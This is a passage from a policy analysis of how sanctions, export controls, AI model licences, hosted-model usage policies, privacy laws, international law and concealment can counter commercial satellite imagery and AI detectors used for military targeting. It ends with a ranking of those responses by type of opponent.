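MizarVision responded to the sanctions within two days by putting a screenshot of the notice in a recruitment advertisement, Liu reports in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride*. The EurAsian Times points out that a sanctions listing cuts a company off from the US financial system and therefore from much of the world's. But that is a weak threat to a company whose customers, staff and bank accounts are mostly in China.

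China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* expects the sanctions to have almost no practical effect. China adopted rules in 2021 that let it forbid companies to obey foreign sanctions it considers unjustified, and both MizarVision and Chang Guang carried on publicly as before. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in June Chang Guang released satellite pictures of the two companies' headquarters and described them as "routine satellite news".

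Chang Guang's history supports this view. The United States first listed the company in December 2023, under an order aimed at Russia. If the later American accusations are true, the company went on to supply the Houthis and then Iran, so the first listing did not stop it. A second listing under a different order adds little to the penalties.

The sanctions also left gaps. The Financial Times reported on leaked documents in which Iran's Revolutionary Guard asked The Earth Eye to take pictures with a satellite that Chang Guang built. According to China in Space, the newspaper also named Emposat, which allegedly handled the satellite's radio links under a 2024 deal. The State Department did not list Emposat, which denied knowing of any military user. Sanctions on Chinese companies also do not affect Russia, whose images were helping Iran choose targets, according to SatNews' *Russian Satellite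 Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026).

The most useful part of sanctions is still the threat to intermediaries. A European reseller has much more to lose than MizarVision and may drop a suspicious customer to protect its American business. Losing such resellers could make MizarVision more dependent on images from Chinese sources, but would not shut it down.

### The lapsed export control on image analysis software

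In January 2020, the US Department of Commerce restricted the export of one kind of software for analysing satellite images. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the control applied only to software built to train a deep convolutional network, an older type of image model, and only if it did all of the following:

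- let users pick out examples of an object, and of things that were not the object, on screen
- standardised the size, colour and rotation of the correct examples
- trained the network on both sets of examples
- found new objects by matching their rotational pattern to that of the examples

A program that let a port company click on cranes and then train a detector might have met all four conditions, but a rival program without the standardising step would not have needed a licence. SAM 3 would almost certainly not have needed one either, because it finds objects from a prompt without further training and its image encoder is a transformer, a different type of network. US export rules also generally do not cover software that its developer has published for anyone to download.

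The temporary control initially lasted a year, and the government could extend it twice while seeking agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The pandemic kept the group from formally meeting in 2020 and limited its talks in 2021, so the members never properly discussed the US proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second extension ran to 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a senior official to find that it served the national interest and to publish the decision.

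No such decision appears in the regulations. The Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still listed the software in June 2026, but with an expiry date of 6 January 2023 for the control, and the list of amendments ends in 2022. The software therefore seems to have fallen into the residual category, EAR99, where most exports need no licence, although other rules still block sales to Iran and to many companies under sanctions.

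Like the old control, a broader one would let Commerce punish an American company that sells software abroad, but not recall a published model or require a licence for a Chinese one. It would mainly burden American firms that sell crop surveys and flood maps to foreign customers. It could still slow exports of specialised military systems, which few companies make and which often come with training and support.

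### Model licences

Developers can use licences to limit what their models are used for. Meta's *SAM License* (2025), which covers SAM 3, bars espionage, activities subject to US arms export rules, and "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes". Meta's *DINOv3 License* applies the same wording to DINOv3, which some developers use as a teacher model when training satellite detectors.

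The ban on military use of SAM 3 is ambiguous. It could cover every military use, or only uses that trade controls already prohibit, in which case an army that may legally buy American software could use the model. It is also unclear whether a human-rights group that uses SAM 3 to count burned-out tanks is doing work "related to" warfare. Companies under sanctions, however, clearly may not use SAM 3 for any purpose.

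Enforcing the licence is much harder. A user who downloads the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it on a computer with no connection to Meta, and the licence states that Meta "does not process any information" about such use. Meta can end the licence of someone who breaks it and demand that they delete the model, but only if it learns of the breach. It would then have to sue in California, and a lawsuit there is unlikely to deter a foreign army.

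On the official download page for a newer version, *SAM 3.1*, Meta asks users to share contact details and accept the terms. The licence lets users pass copies on, so Meta's list of people who requested the model doesn't cover everyone who has it. The terms therefore mainly affect organisations with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A publicly traded defence contractor in Europe may avoid SAM 3 because of them, but an armed group will probably ignore them.

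### Usage policies and hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers has more control because it handles every request. It can see the images, prompts, account and payment method. It can refuse a request, close an account or keep records for an investigation. If one customer submitted thousands of image tiles of airfields and asked the model to find every aircraft, the company could notice.

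But the company usually cannot tell why a customer wants an image analyzed. A journalist checking damage and an officer planning an attack may submit the same picture with the same question. The company also cannot tell what happens to the answer. To find out more, it would have to examine its customers' work closely, which would worry aid groups and newspapers that handle confidential material.

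The main AI companies have also loosened their restrictions on military use. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, although it kept bans on developing weapons and harming people. Meta's terms for its Llama language models forbid military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic has forbidden customers to use Claude to develop weapons or track people without their consent, but has allowed some exceptions for government customers. These rules increasingly depend on who the customer is, so companies may refuse a small armed group but serve a large army.

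Specialised detectors that anyone can run at home are better than hosted models at finding objects in overhead images, so a satellite analyst who lost access to a hosted model could still do that work. Hosted models matter more for translating posts, matching ship records and identifying people, so monitoring is likely to be most useful for those tasks.

### Limits on military training data

Restricting labelled images might seem more promising, because published detectors are still bad at telling types of military equipment apart. To build one that does so reliably, a developer would need many examples of each type, labelled by someone who knows the equipment.

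Limits on releasing image collections would come too late for those already public, such as the MAR20 collection of military aircraft, because nobody can withdraw the existing copies. Limits may also have less effect on simple tasks, which may need few examples, as the Missouri team's search for missile sites showed.

New collections are easier to protect, particularly those that armed forces build from their own sensors. Ukraine's library of labelled drone footage would be valuable to an enemy and hard to recreate from public sources. Companies that sell labelled images of airbases could check buyers as carefully as they check buyers of new satellite images. Such limits would mostly slow smaller states and armed groups, because a major state can take and label its own images. They would also deprive independent researchers of the data they need to measure how often military detectors make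 mistakes.

### Laws on selling location data

Privacy laws act on a different source, the phone records that can reveal where people gather. Two US measures restrict sales to foreign adversaries, while European law regulates the data more broadly:

| Law | Data it covers | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (2024) | Sensitive data about people living in the United States, including location to within 1,850 feet (564 m) and membership of the armed forces | Data brokers' transfers to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies they control | Apps that sell data they collected themselves |
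| US Justice Department's data security rule (2025) | Location to within 1 km for more than 1,000 US devices, or for any number of devices in listed sensitive areas | Sales to those four countries, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to them | Smaller sets of data from unlisted places |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (2018) | Any data about an identifiable person, mainly people in the EU, whatever their nationality | Collection, use or sale without a legal basis, such as consent | Sellers outside Europe |

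The 2024 act describes the people it protects as residing in the United States, so its coverage of a soldier stationed in Kuwait could be disputed. The Justice Department's rule avoids this problem by covering devices linked to Americans anywhere. But outside the listed areas, it allows the sale of data from a few hundred phones, which may be all a buyer interested in a single unit needs.

Both measures depend on the seller knowing who the buyer is. An adversary can buy through a company in a third country, and Sherman describes many brokers' checks on customers as very weak. The Justice Department's rule is meant to close this route by requiring American sellers to include a contract term that bars foreign buyers from reselling the data to the six countries. A dishonest intermediary can ignore the contract, but a broker that is careless about its buyers risks prosecution.

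European privacy law protects American soldiers in Germany as fully as German civilians. A phone's location trail counts as personal data if someone can link it to the phone's owner, even if no name is attached. Yet a US broker gave journalists the German phone data described earlier. European regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but they have difficulty collecting if the company has no office or property in Europe.

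After Central Command disclosed its threat reports, Sherman called for restrictions on data collection as well as brokers' sales. Limits on collection take effect earlier, because an adversary cannot buy or steal data that was never collected. Sherman also argues that governments have left gaps in privacy law partly for national security reasons, and that these gaps now endanger their own forces. US agencies buy the same kind of data, so a strong privacy law would deprive them of a source too.

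Legitimate users would also lose something. City planners use phone data to study traffic, and epidemiologists use it to study how diseases spread. The journalists who exposed the problem in Germany relied on a sample that a broker gave them. Legislators could protect much of this work by allowing data about groups of people while banning the sale of individuals' location trails.

### When a supplier is responsible for an attack

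International law might hold a state responsible for the images its companies supply. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what a private company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the particular operation. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

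MizarVision's known links to the Chinese state would not meet the International Court's test. An order from Beijing to photograph a particular base for Iran would probably meet it, but American officials have not publicly shown that Beijing gave one.

A state can also be responsible for knowingly helping another state break international law. Some lawyers think knowledge is enough, while others, citing the commission's commentary, would require proof that the state intended to help. Under either view, the attack has to be unlawful. Iran would argue that it struck American bases in self-defence, and the United States would reject that.

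The older law of neutrality is more permissive. The Hague Convention of 1907 does not oblige a neutral state to stop private companies from exporting arms to a country at war. China could argue that the same applies to satellite images. Critics reply that this argument made more sense when governments left arms makers alone, whereas states now license satellite operators and can order them to stop.

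The United States has reason to be careful about widening these rules. Ukrainian troops use images from Vantor, an American company that the US government licenses, to attack Russian forces. If supplying such images made a state responsible for the strikes, or a party to the war, Russia could hold that against the United States.

Individual employees could be guilty of aiding a war crime, but only if the attack was a war crime, which a strike on a military radar normally isn't. Here too, courts differ on what the helper must have known or intended. Some international tribunals have required only that the helper knew of the crime, whereas the International Criminal Court's statute requires that the helper acted for the purpose of facilitating it.

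Employees could also lose their legal protection from attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regards passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as direct participation in hostilities. Its 2009 guidance requires a close causal link to a specific harm. An analyst who sent an army a vehicle's current position might meet that test, but one who publicly posted a week-old picture probably would not, although some governments take a broader view of what counts as participation.

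Victims may sue in national courts, but US law makes such suits hard to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by hosting the attackers' organisation along with everyone else. The plaintiffs needed to show conscious, culpable participation. Under that reasoning, a company that published images for everyone would be harder to hold liable than one that accepted orders from an armed group. It would also be much harder to win a lawsuit on the State Department's published case against MizarVision than to impose sanctions on that basis.

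### What the law requires of an attacker who uses a detector

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but customary law also binds them to the basic duty to take feasible precautions.

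A detector's confidence score does not satisfy this duty by itself. An attacker who fired at everything the coastguard's detector marked would be wrong 85 per cent of the time, even if it reported high confidence each time. To know whether a label is reliable enough to act on, the attacker would have to test the detector on similar images and check its detections against a separate source. Even a correct label may not be enough, because it may not show that a building has become a school, as in Minab.

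The law does not set a minimum probability that a target is military. Some lawyers ask only whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have attacked. Others want the required certainty to rise with the number of civilians at risk, so a label that was good enough to justify attacking a lone vehicle in a desert would not justify attacking the same vehicle beside a clinic.

Lawyers also disagree about how much verification people may leave to software. The ICRC maintains that people must make the legal judgements and that software can only support them. The US government has argued in UN talks on autonomous weapons that automated identification can reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more accurate. Both positions leave the commander responsible, but they differ over whether a well-tested system can replace a person looking at the image. The answer matters more as the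 number of targets grows. If each check took two minutes, a staff striking 340 targets a day would need about 11 hours to look at each one once.

These duties restrain armies that investigate mistakes and punish carelessness. They do little against an attacker that doesn't care whether it hits civilians.

### Dispersal, movement, cover and decoys

Concealment is the only one of these responses that a defender can carry out alone. It works against images from any country, whether an opponent bought them, stole them or took them itself. *Responding to OSINT*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the United States check how visible its activities are in open sources and plan assuming that others can see them. It also recommends keeping restrictions on data narrow and temporary.

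Dispersal makes the opponent look in more places. A company that parks 12 cash vans at one depot can lose them all in one raid. If it spreads them over 12 depots, a raid reaches only one van. A thief who wanted a new 50 cm picture of every depot each day would also pay about $1.3 million a year, instead of $110,000 for one depot. But the company now needs 12 fences, 12 sets of guards and more mechanics. An air force that spreads its aircraft over many airfields has the same problem with fuel, spare parts and air defences.

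Moving equipment makes satellite images of it go out of date. Suppose a crane stays in one place for three days on average. The earlier formula gives a 72 per cent chance that it is still there a day after a satellite photographs it. Moving it three times as often reduces the chance to 37 per cent, but requires three times as many journeys and leaves less time for lifting. The moves also have to be irregular, because an aircraft that leaves every morning and returns to the same spot every night gains little protection.

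Cover hides an object without moving it. A solid roof blocks the view of both optical and radar satellites, while a cloth sheet may block only that of optical ones. Large shelters are expensive and take months to build. They are also visible from space, so an opponent may attack a shelter without knowing what is inside.

Decoys exploit the detector's reliance on appearance. If a cash-transport company sends out ten identical vans and only two carry money, robbers who can stop one van have a 20 per cent chance of picking one with money. But the eight empty vans cost money to run, and they don't help if the robbers can stop all ten. Cheap drones weaken decoys because an attacker with enough drones can hit both the decoys and the real targets. The laws of war allow decoys and camouflage but forbid disguising an armed force as civilians or medical staff in order to attack.

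Forces also have to hide the signals that reveal where to look. From November 2023 to June 2024, the Houthis attacked about 50 ships, and CSIS reports that they used AIS ship-tracking data available by subscription. Switching off its AIS transponder does not immediately help a ship on a predictable route. If it keeps sailing at 30 km/h along the same lane, an opponent can expect it 150 km further on after five hours. Switching off the transponder also removes a signal that helps other ships avoid a collision.

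Hiding an aircraft may not be enough if the aircraft that support it can be tracked. Stealth bombers rarely broadcast their positions, but the tankers that refuel them often do. MizarVision compared tanker tracks with known and suspected bomber movements to look for patterns, according to the EurAsian Times, which could not verify the results. Tankers could also switch off their transponders, but this would create some risk for airliners in the same airspace.

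Personal phones create a similar choice, because leaving them behind would protect troops from data brokers better than any privacy law but would cut soldiers on a long deployment off from their main contact with home. Dispersal can also shift the danger to civilians. Spreading vehicles through a town conflicts with the 1977 protocol, which requires defenders to avoid placing military objects in or near crowded areas as far as they can.

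### Which responses work against whom

The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above. For each kind of opponent, 1 marks the response likely to be most effective. The ranking covers only the measures in this section, so it excludes image withholding.

| Response | Major state | Smaller state | Armed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanctions on suppliers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
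| Limits on selling personal data | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Legal responsibility | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Controls on software and training data | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Concealment ranks first in every column, but it is least effective against a major state. A country with hundreds of satellites can look again within minutes or hours, and it has other sensors to check for decoys. Privacy laws rank second against major states because those states have the computers and analysts to exploit bulk phone data. Major states can also steal data they can't buy, so the laws would reduce the supply without ending it. Sanctions hardly affect a country that has its own satellite industry.

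A smaller state depends more on foreign suppliers, which sanctions can target. The effect varies with where the supplier does business. A European reseller would probably stop selling, but a Chinese operator protected by its government might not. The supplier's government may also hesitate if it fears blame for an attack, but the law on such responsibility is too unsettled to deter it much.

Moving potential targets even once a day can be very effective against an armed group, because the group can rarely afford a second picture, but fuel depots and barracks cannot be moved. Sanctions make sellers wary of unknown customers and complicate payment, though a friendly state can still supply the group directly. Hosted AI services can close the group's accounts, which matters more to a group without engineers than to a government. None of these measures stops the group from reading labelled pictures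 that others have published for free.
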